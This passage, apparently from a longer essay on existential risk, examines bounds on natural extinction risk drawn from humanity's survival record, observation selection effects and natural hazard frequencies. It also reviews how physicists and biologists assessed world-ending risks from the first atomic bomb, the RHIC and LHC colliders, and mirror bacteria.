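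The lifespans of those species give similar figures, however. Half of all known hominin species lasted less than about 620,000 years, or about 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk of extinction was constant, these medians imply a yearly risk between 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. Estimates for mammals in general are mostly lower, though the highest, about 1 in 560,000, is above the tightest bound. Humans also have advantages over a typical mammal, since we are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything.

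### Whether survivors can trust the record

Nobody can look into the past and find that their own species died out. This may create an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record. If every human species that produces scientists has a long history behind it, our own long history may be no evidence of how great the danger is.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the worry with a toy model that assigns one probability to a catastrophe striking and another to humans surviving it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom later gave a numerical example. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a giant eruption in each period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Among histories with survivors, eruptions appear in only about one period in eleven, because humans rarely survive histories with many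 eruptions. The survivors' record would therefore understate the eruption rate by a factor of 5.5.

Max Tegmark and Bostrom went further in 2005, arguing that if intelligent life needs at least 4.6 billion years to arise, Earth's survival for that long cannot rule out even a catastrophe that typically sterilises our part of the universe every thousand years. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* therefore uses the times at which habitable planets form to bound the rate of such catastrophes without relying on Earth's survival.

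Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test their result against this worry. They suppose that early humans had to take a further step, such as developing language, writing or science, before they could become observers who study their own past. They then assume that humans became observers before dying out, and ask how strongly a 200,000-year record still counts against a high extinction rate. The answer depends on how the step happens, so they try four models.

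In the first model, the step is a single lucky event, such as a mutation that made complex language possible, and it is equally likely every year. Suppose that human species typically die out within a thousand years, while the step typically takes a million. Nearly all these species would disappear before producing an observer. In the rare exceptions, the step would come early, after about a thousand years on average. Their observers would look back on a short history, whereas ours is long. Even people who exist only by great luck can therefore learn something from the length of their record.

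The bound moves little because, however rare the step is, the expression e^(−μt) changes at most to (1 + μt)e^(−μt). As μt increases, the new factor grows slowly while the exponential shrinks fast. Both bounds therefore weaken by less than a factor of two, from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 51,000, and from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

The second model makes the step more likely as time passes, perhaps because populations grow. The third requires several steps in a row. Both make early observers scarcer and so increase the bias, but the effect is modest unless the models' assumptions are extreme. The third model needs about sixteen steps to make a 200,000-year record typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000. The chance of completing them all within the first 10,000 years would then be less than one in a trillion.

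The fourth model can weaken the bound or remove it entirely. It assumes that humans become observers after a fixed time *τ*, never earlier, so the expression becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)) and only the years after *τ* count as evidence. If *τ* were 195,000 years, only 5,000 years would count, and the one-in-ten bound would weaken to 1 in 2,200 a year. If *τ* were the full 200,000, there would be no bound, because every species with observers would find a record at least that long, however dangerous its world.

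Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this model implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000, humans would have needed extraordinary luck to last 200,000 years (they put the odds at 1 in 200 million, though their formula gives the 1 in 485 million above). Anyone who accepts that much luck should also allow some tiny chance that people could have become observers early, which is enough to restore most of the bound. They add that the timing of modern behaviour was not fixed. It became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago.

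In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that no correction is needed. Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She studies Earth's history, sees that humans have lasted a long time, and concludes that their extinction rate is low. A human who knows the same facts should conclude the same, because the only other thing the human knows, "I am a human and not a Martian", has no bearing on the rate.

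Thomas also thinks the four models are wrong to treat the fact that humans lasted long enough to become observers as background, when it is itself evidence that the extinction rate is low. The probability of all the evidence under a given rate μ is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that humans who lasted this long would have become observers by now. That chance is the same for every extinction rate, so it cancels when we compare rates. The original bound then returns in full, even in the fixed-time model.

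Thomas treats the eruptions similarly. He accepts that if the chance of an eruption is 50%, survivors will see eruptions less often than that. But a long survival also makes it less credible that the chance was ever so high, and the two effects cancel out. The algebra is hard to fault, but it remains open to dispute how people should reason about their own existence when the number of observers depends on chance, and Thomas expects his view on that to be controversial. If he is wrong, the bound weakens by less than a factor of two when observers depend on a single lucky step, and by more when they depend on several. It becomes useless only if human development followed a nearly fixed timetable.

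### Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars

We can also check the bound against how often nature produces events that could kill everyone. The bound would be wrong if something certain to kill us happened more often than it allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected these frequencies, and astronomers have since revised several of them.

*NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroids that come near Earth, puts the average time between impacts by asteroids more than a kilometre across at 570,000 to 660,000 years. Many people would probably survive one of those. Asteroids more than five kilometres across are more likely to cause extinction, and *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts* (Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi, 2021) estimates that they hit Earth once every 30 to 60 million years. The rate in NEOMOD 3 is consistent with the more frequent end of that range.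 The 2019 paper relied on a 1994 estimate of once every 6 million years, so this danger now looks at least five times smaller. It is smaller still for the coming century, because astronomers have found most of the large asteroids and none of those is on course for Earth.

*The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) estimates that super-eruptions, which throw out at least 1,000 gigatonnes of material, happen every 17,000 years on average, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. Earlier estimates of their frequency were far lower. *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* (Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer, 2004) lists only 42 from the past 36 million years, but geologists miss many old eruptions, and Rougier and colleagues allowed for this.

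A frequency of one super-eruption every 17,000 years is just below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' most cautious bound of 1 in 14,000 per year, although they write that it exceeds that bound. It is about five times their less cautious bound of 1 in 87,000, which therefore implies that a typical super-eruption has at most about a 20% chance of killing everyone. The bound from the whole genus reduces this to about 2%.

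The eruption of Toba in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, suggests that the true chance of a natural catastrophe wiping out humanity is low. It threw out about ten times as much material as the threshold for a super-eruption, and some researchers once thought it had nearly killed off our species. But climate records from Africa, averaged over decades, show no severe volcanic winter, and people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most other great apes show no collapse in numbers at the time, which makes it harder to argue that humans survived only by a fluke. Estimates of how often eruptions as large as Toba's occur range from once every 60,000 years to once every 6 million years.

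Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava, are rarer and much worse than other volcanic eruptions. They occur roughly once every 20 to 30 million years, and geologists have linked several to mass extinctions.

A supernova, the explosion of a star, could destroy Earth's ozone layer if it happened close enough. *Terrestrial Effects of Nearby Supernovae* (2023) raises the lethal distance from the usual 8 to 10 parsecs to about 20, or 65 light years. The distance could be anywhere from 4 to 160 parsecs, depending on how easily cosmic rays pass through the magnetic fields between the supernova and Earth. Although doubling the distance includes many more stars, *X-Ray Luminous Supernovae* (2022) estimates about one supernova within 20 parsecs every 250 million years, with a wide margin of error. *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (2025), which counts the hot, massive stars near the Sun, estimates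 one every 400 million years.

Gamma-ray bursts are narrow beams of intense radiation that can do similar damage from much further away. *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?* (2024) starts from the brightest burst on record. Its simple calculation gives one extinction-level burst at Earth every 100 million years, and its more detailed calculation gives one every 520 million years. *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (2026) uses a probability of about 50% for at least one lethal burst at Earth's position in the past 500 million years, which is closer to the detailed estimate.

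| Event | Average interval in the 2019 paper | More recent estimates | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 1 km | 500,000 years | 570,000–660,000 years | about 1 in 6,000 |
| Asteroid over 5 km | 6 million years | 30–60 million years | 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 600,000 |
| Super-eruption | 17,000 or 1.1 million years | none | 1 in 170, at the higher frequency |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years | none | about 1 in 320,000 |
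| Supernova within lethal range | 100 million years | 250–400 million years | 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 4 million |
| Lethal gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 100–520 million years | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 5 million |

The highest rates for large asteroids, flood basalts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts add up to about one event every ten million years. Even if every event killed everybody, the risk would be about 1 in 100,000 a century, less than a tenth of the tightest bound from human survival. The total leaves out super-eruptions, disease and anything unknown, which is one reason Ord's judgement of the total natural risk, about 1 in 10,000 a century, is higher.

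The fossil record also helps bound the risk from unknown natural hazards. Palaeontologists count five major mass extinctions and thirteen lesser ones in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years from all causes, known or unknown. A natural hazard that often wiped out widespread species is very unlikely to be missing from this record, although one that threatened only humans might not appear in it.

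### Baum's objection

In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Seth Baum (2022) accepts that unsurvivable natural events must be very rare, but denies that this makes natural hazards a minor problem. He argues that people over the past 200,000 years lived so differently from us that their survival is weak evidence about our own prospects. They lived in small, scattered groups and found their own food, whereas billions of people now depend on electricity, trade and distant farms. Some changes, such as medicine and our greater numbers, make us safer, but others make us more fragile.

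Solar storms are his clearest example. One disrupted telegraph systems in 1859, and estimates of how often such storms occur range from once in 100 years to once in 500. Hunter-gatherers lived through hundreds of them unharmed, but that isn't evidence that an electrical grid will withstand one. A storm like the one in 1859 could now damage power networks, pipelines and satellites, and there is evidence of even stronger storms in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE.

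Disease also spreads differently now. A pathogen that once killed an isolated group and died out with its hosts might have left no archaeological trace, but air travel could now carry the same pathogen around the world. Baum therefore thinks the prehistoric record is compatible even with a high risk of extinction from natural pandemics today.

His second point is that a collapse of civilisation from which people never recovered would, like extinction, be an existential catastrophe, because it could destroy most of humanity's potential. The bounds from human survival do not cover this risk, because civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and nothing like today's global economy existed until very recently. Our ancestors may have lived through many events that would have brought down a modern society.

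Baum gives collapse a moral weight between 0, if it has no lasting importance, and 1, if it is as bad as extinction. The weight depends mainly on whether survivors would rebuild. Bostrom and Ord think they very probably would, while Baum and other colleagues are less optimistic. If a collapse were a tenth as bad as extinction but a hundred times more likely, it would still contribute ten times as much to total expected harm.

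Third, human choices affect how much harm a natural event does. Baum follows the standard practice of dividing risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it, and their vulnerability once exposed. People can't choose when a volcano erupts, but they can build refuges to reduce exposure, and they decide how much food to store and how many essential industries to put in one place. A moderate eruption near Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of semiconductors, could do far more damage than its size would suggest. People can also turn a small natural event into a huge disaster. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid or meteor impact led to some kind of military reaction, and he fears that a government might mistake the explosion from an impact for a nuclear attack.

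He finds only one natural hazard, the explosion of a nearby star, in which human activity makes no difference, because nothing we can now do would save us. He suggests that it may be better to drop the distinction between natural and man-made catastrophes.

The objection is strong against anyone who infers from prehistoric survival that modern society is safe, but it is weaker as evidence that natural risk is high. Baum describes ways disaster could happen without estimating how likely most of them are, and he calls his conclusions about the size of the risk tentative. He cites an estimate that a pandemic killing at least 0.1% of the world's population has a 1.6% chance of starting each year, but COVID-19 passed that threshold without threatening to end civilisation. Existing studies of solar storms predict up to trillions of dollars in damage and several years of recovery. That would be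 terrible but well short of collapse, though nobody has closely studied whether a solar storm could cause collapse.

Snyder-Beattie and Ord commented on a draft of Baum's paper but do not seem to have published a reply. Their 2019 paper already answers part of the objection. It states that the bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and gives travel-borne disease and an asteroid impact mistaken for an attack as examples of risks that may have grown. It also shows how to use the bounds in such cases. For natural disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, on the most cautious bound, or 870, on the tightest. If modern conditions have more than doubled a natural risk, most of the resulting risk comes from human activity.

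This answer works for extinction but not for collapse, which the bounds do not cover. It also makes part of the disagreement a matter of labels. Baum would class the danger of a solar storm to a power grid as a natural risk, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would attribute most of it to people. If a natural hazard is defined by its origin, the storm is natural, and the grid's fragility is a by-product of ordinary activity rather than a dangerous experiment. So even if Baum is right about the size of these risks, they do not show that asteroids and volcanoes are in themselves more dangerous than the bounds allow. The risks do give us more reason to prepare for such events, because food stores and stronger infrastructure would help in many kinds of disaster.

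### What a short record can tell us

Baum also uses a simple formula for estimating the probability of something that has never happened. If *n* periods have passed without a failure, the estimated probability of failure in each period is:

**P = 1/(3n)**

The formula gives the rate at which a clean record would have had a probability of about 72%. For 200,000 years without human extinction, that rate is about 2 in a million a year, or 0.2% per thousand years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derive a much higher figure, 1 in 87,000 a year, from the same 200,000 years. The two figures don't conflict, because theirs is an upper bound and this one is an estimate.

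Baum then applies the formula to nuclear weapons, which were 77 years old when he wrote, and gets about 4 in 1,000 a year, more than two thousand times the natural figure. Only *n* changed in the calculation. The formula gives microwave ovens the same yearly chance of ending humanity because they are about as old as nuclear weapons. It doesn't account for how many warheads exist, who controls them or what they would do to the climate.

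The survival method has the same limitation. With a record of 77 years, the one-in-ten standard gives an upper bound of about 3% a year, and the one-in-a-million standard gives about 18%. At 3% a year, humanity would have about a 5% chance of lasting another century. A record of 77 years without extinction cannot rule out a risk that high, but it gives us no reason to believe in one either, and the true risk could still be close to zero. For a technology that nobody has built yet, *n* is zero and the formula gives no answer.

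So a case that man-made risks are larger has to rest on something besides their short history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer some such evidence, though they admit it is far more speculative than their bounds. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the lower of Kennedy's odds implies a risk of about 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times their most cautious bound on the natural risk.

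The comparison depends on one man's impression and an assumed figure of one in a thousand. It also compares an exceptionally dangerous year with an average one. Spread over the eight decades since 1945, the risk from 1962 alone is about 1 in 240,000 a year. That is well below the bounds from 200,000 years of survival but still more than three times the tightest bound, even with the risk in every other year of the nuclear age counted as zero.

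## Case histories: projects whose makers had to ask whether they might end the world

We can learn little from the short record of a new technology, but its developers can sometimes work out in advance whether it could destroy the world. Physicists tried to do this for the first atomic bomb and for two particle colliders. Biologists are now doing it for a kind of bacterium that nobody has made yet. Russell's imaginary black-hole makers would face the same question, so these cases show what sort of answer they could get and whether anyone would have acted on an alarming one.

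### The first atomic bomb

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, wanted to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. (Germany had mostly given up by 1942, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, but the Americans learned this only late in the war.)

Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, suggested that the explosion of an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air and make its nitrogen fuse too, so the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

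Hans Bethe, another Los Alamos physicist, dismissed the idea immediately, but colleagues went on to study it in detail. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a secret report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, sets out the calculation. IF PAN, the physics institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, dates the report to April 1946, nine months after Trinity, the first bomb test, so it cannot have reassured anyone that day. But according to Inside Science, physicists already knew by then that ignition was impossible, and Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on whether the test would wipe out all life.

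Nuclear fusion can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments collide with other nuclei and give them energy. The nuclei pass some of this energy to electrons, which emit radiation as they get hot. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating the next layer. So the reaction has to produce heat faster than the electrons radiate it away.

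Konopinski and his colleagues compared the rates of energy gain and loss over a range of temperatures and deliberately exaggerated the danger. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed that nuclei fuse practically whenever they touch, and that every fusion releases as much energy as the most productive of the likely reactions. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at about 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains.

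No bomb of the time could have come close to producing that temperature in enough air. The hot region would have to be large enough to keep the fragments inside, which meant a ball of air 57 metres in radius. To heat it, a bomb would have to split more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear material even if all the energy went into the air, and the expected share was at most 1%. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a much larger fireball, the escaping radiation would also gain energy from the electrons it hit, which would cool the air further and stop the reaction.

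"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" was more guarded than the story usually suggests. The paper found it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but left open a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way. It also called for further work, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

The best-known number in the story comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the project, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, rather than from the project's report, LA-602. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that Compton said he had decided to stop if the chance of global catastrophe proved to be more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent could not see how any meaningful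 calculation had produced this figure, since LA-602 contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. In 2000 he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". The physicist Max Tegmark nevertheless named his "Compton constant" for AI after it.

Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that Compton probably did say this and considered a risk of about three in a million barely acceptable. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Some people might accept that in a war that was killing tens of millions, but the risk also fell on everyone in the countries that were not fighting.

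If the calculation had shown that the air would ignite, it would almost certainly have stopped the bomb, because nobody could use a weapon that also destroyed its owner. It is much less clear whether a small but real probability would have stopped it. Buck also reported that Compton told Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, that all work should stop if there was even the slightest chance of catastrophe. That is a stricter rule than three in a million, and there is no sign that the project formally adopted either.

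### The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider

Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at unprecedented energies. They wanted to study quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, under extreme conditions.

Public worry began in 1999 with a question about black holes. Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist, replied in *Scientific American* that the collider could not credibly make one. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he added, apparently as an afterthought, that the collider might make a new form of matter called strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a surge of media inquiries after his comments.

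Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, called up and down. Some theorists have suggested that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, could be more stable. A strangelet is a small lump of this matter. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would surround itself with electrons as an ordinary nucleus does. But a negative one would attract a nucleus and absorb it, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how this might end in an explosion like a supernova, with the Earth reduced to a ball about 100 metres in radius.

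Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to investigate. The revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, lists four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, the collider must be able to make such lumps, and their stable form must have a negative charge. The physicists thought each condition unlikely. Using a model that fits data from earlier experiments, and generous assumptions, they estimated that a typical dangerous strangelet would appear once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making one was about 2 in 10³⁵.

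This estimate depends on the theory being right, so they checked it against evidence from the Moon. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei, have been hitting the Moon's surface for about five billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, one should have turned the Moon into strange matter by now.

Jaffe and colleagues start from the number of comparable collisions on the Moon. They divide this number by a million, because a strangelet made there would be moving fast and would probably break up before it came to rest. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be almost at rest when it forms. Dividing the number of collisions at RHIC by the reduced number on the Moon gives an upper bound on the risk over ten years.

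| Collisions that count as comparable | Number on the Moon | After allowing for break-up | Bound on the risk from RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | none |

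The Moon's survival is weaker evidence of RHIC's safety the more closely natural collisions must resemble RHIC's to count. Jaffe and colleagues took the bound in the top row most seriously because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was heavy enough to make them.

The bounds are also less certain than they look. Each is the rate at which we would expect the Moon to have encountered one dangerous strangelet so far, but at that rate it would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving. Under the one-in-ten standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to human survival, every bound in the table would be 2.3 times weaker.

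Dar and colleagues looked for an upper limit on the risk that would hold even if every strangelet formed at rest, in which case the Moon's survival would not show that RHIC was safe. They considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars, end up inside forming stars and blow them up. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, which limits how often this can happen. The resulting limit for RHIC was about 2 in a billion a year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

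But this bound also has a gap, as Jaffe and colleagues point out, because a strangelet might survive long enough to start a disaster on Earth but decay in space before any star formed around it. They add that a gap in the evidence from nature does not make a dangerous strangelet more likely, and that their case for safety rests mainly on theory.

#### Kent's objection

The first version of the Brookhaven report was much less cautious about the numbers. According to Kent, it said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 over ten years still left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues concluded from their own bound that the collider was safe to run for 500 million years. If the true risk were as high as their bound allows, running it for that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

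Kent's main objection is that these bounds are small only until one considers how many people would die. Using the bound of 2 in 100 million and a world population of six billion, he calculates:

**expected deaths = (2 ÷ 100,000,000) × 6,000,000,000 = 120**

He thinks nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Since people usually prefer to avoid gambles with very large losses, he argues, a small chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives. The weakest of the revised bounds he considers, 1 in 100,000, would allow 60,000 expected deaths. Expected deaths fall below one only if the risk is below about 1.6 in 10 billion, and only the bound in the top row of the table is that low.

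He also compares the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which capped the yearly risk of killing about five people at one in a million. Applied consistently to the whole world, that standard would require a yearly extinction risk well below 1 in 10¹⁵, even without counting future generations.

Álvaro de Rújula, who co-wrote the supernova argument, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He had a point if anybody took the result, 120 deaths, as a prediction. Kent stresses that a bound is not an estimate and that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. He objects to the claim that the bounds were reassuring on their own, and he won that argument. The Brookhaven physicists withdrew their comforting descriptions and wrote that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. They relied instead on theory, which Kent did not try to assess.

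Brookhaven had told the public that the risk was negligible. Kent points out that the experiment's benefits might justify taking the risk but couldn't make it negligible. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN also discussed defending the bounds on the risk by comparing them with the natural risk from asteroids, which Kent thought was a poor excuse for adding an avoidable risk.

The review probably could not have stopped the collider unless it had found a positive reason to expect disaster. The laboratory was already preparing to switch the machine on, its director chose the reviewers, and nobody had said beforehand what level of risk would be too high. Kent understood that the government had approved the experiments partly because of the original report, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the report was revised. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still referred readers to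 the original. Kent wanted laboratories to agree on risk limits in advance and to involve experts with no stake in the result. He also thought that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could have made the bounds on the risk much tighter.

### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to test the standard theory of particles by colliding protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. By the time it was nearly ready, people were again worried about black holes.

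In ordinary physics, the LHC is far too weak to make a black hole. But some theories add extra dimensions of space, which would make gravity much stronger over very short distances, and in those theories the LHC might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect such a hole to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. If it didn't, it might settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow the planet.

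Steven Giddings, a physicist in California, and Michelangelo Mangano, who worked at CERN, spent nine months on the problem. Their 2008 paper, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, begins with the reasons to expect the black holes to evaporate. Besides Hawking's calculation, they cite a general rule of quantum mechanics that a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless some conserved property prevents it. These black holes would have no such property.

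They then ask what would happen if this were wrong. Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more than enough energy to make the same holes, but those holes would be moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through. A hole with an electric charge would slow down and stop inside the Earth. Most would start out with a charge, so the Earth's survival is good evidence that charged holes are harmless. Only a stable hole that also lost its charge could be dangerous. Losing its charge depends on the same quantum principles as evaporation, so it would be strange for a hole to lose its charge and not evaporate.

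The rest of the paper assumes that this strange combination occurs anyway. How fast a hole could grow depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its normal strength. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the hole could not seriously damage the Earth before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, white dwarfs provide evidence. These remains of burnt-out stars are so dense that they would stop even the fast holes made by cosmic rays, and the holes would then consume them. In some versions of the theory, no heavy white dwarf could last more than a few thousand years, yet astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every version of the theory falls into at least one. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide a further check.

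Where they were uncertain, Giddings and Mangano made the worst-case assumption that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. They concluded that such black holes posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but did not put a probability on the risk.

Their analysis could have delayed the LHC if it had found a range of theories that neither argument covered. CERN could also have dismissed such a gap as too speculative because, like Brookhaven, it had no agreed limit on acceptable risk. The analysis appeared in June 2008, and the first beam circulated in the LHC that September.

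### When the safety argument may be wrong

Even an excellent argument can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion really gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. To find the overall chance, we have to include the possibility that it isn't:

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

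Here X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound. P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is the probability if it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the total risk. The possibility that the argument is sound adds less than one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. With a population of 6.5 billion, expected deaths rise from 6.5 to about 6,500. Nearly all the risk comes from the chance of a flaw in the argument, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help.

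Putting the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, though the rate in physics may be lower. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know that lives depend on getting them right. The supernova argument for RHIC takes around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of error.

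Nuclear physics has also produced a dangerous mistake of this kind, made by experts who knew that the stakes were high. Designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons from the Castle Bravo test of 1954 and got 15, because they had wrongly left one form of lithium out of their model of the reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

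Ord and colleagues' other example is less convincing. RHIC had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case did not account for observation selection effects. They corrected for this and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year, a tighter bound than the supernova argument had given, so correcting the omission revealed no danger. If Thomas is right that survivors need no such correction, the omission was not a mistake.

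Applied to the LHC, the formula gives a demanding test. If we accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if it is flawed must be below about 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified a figure that low and that the existing safety report should not be the final word, though they expected the LHC to go ahead.

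The weak point is the 0.15%. Finding a mistake in a proof that a dropped pencil won't destroy the world shouldn't make us think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will. A disaster at the LHC would still need extra dimensions, black holes that don't evaporate and some way for them to lose their charge. Ord and colleagues reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so the tiny risks of dropping it and not dropping it cancel out. Physicists can at least describe a mechanism by which a collider might do so. But we can't tell from the mechanism whether to use 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, and the estimated risk depends almost entirely on that choice.

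Independent arguments are the best protection against a flawed one, and Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for providing several. If three arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a billion. In practice the errors are probably related, because the same people may have made the arguments, or the arguments may all rely on the same misunderstood physics. Kent similarly warned that the bounds on RHIC's risk drawn from the Moon's survival also relied on theoretical assumptions about strangelets.

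### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of its basic building blocks. Some biologists hoped that mirror versions would lead to better medicines and help explain how life works, and some of them wanted to build a whole mirror cell. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the US National Science Foundation awarded three million dollars in 2019 to a group that planned to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

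A mirror bacterium could be dangerous because living things recognise one another partly by the shape of their molecules. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that many immune defences would probably fail to recognise such a bacterium, which could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it, so it could spread through the environment with little to stop it.

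The 38 authors were experts in fields including immunology, plant disease, ecology and synthetic biology, and two were Nobel laureates. Some had been trying to build what they were warning about. Kate Adamala, a biochemist who had worked towards mirror cells, told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that she could list the steps needed to make one, none of which depended on a breakthrough that might never happen. People rarely exaggerate the case against their own research, which makes the warning more persuasive. The physicists who reviewed the colliders had the opposite incentive, although that doesn't make them wrong.

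"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommends against research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless evidence emerges that they would not be exceptionally dangerous. This reverses the burden of proof that applied at Brookhaven, where the reviewers saw no reason to delay. If the fears are mistaken, they may be hard to disprove, because the most direct test would be to make the organism.

The warning seems to have worked so far. Researchers, funders and policymakers later signed a joint statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. But the statement's organisers argued in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint is not enough, because if the technology became available, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined person from misusing it. Such misuse would turn the hazard of a deliberate project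 into intended harm.

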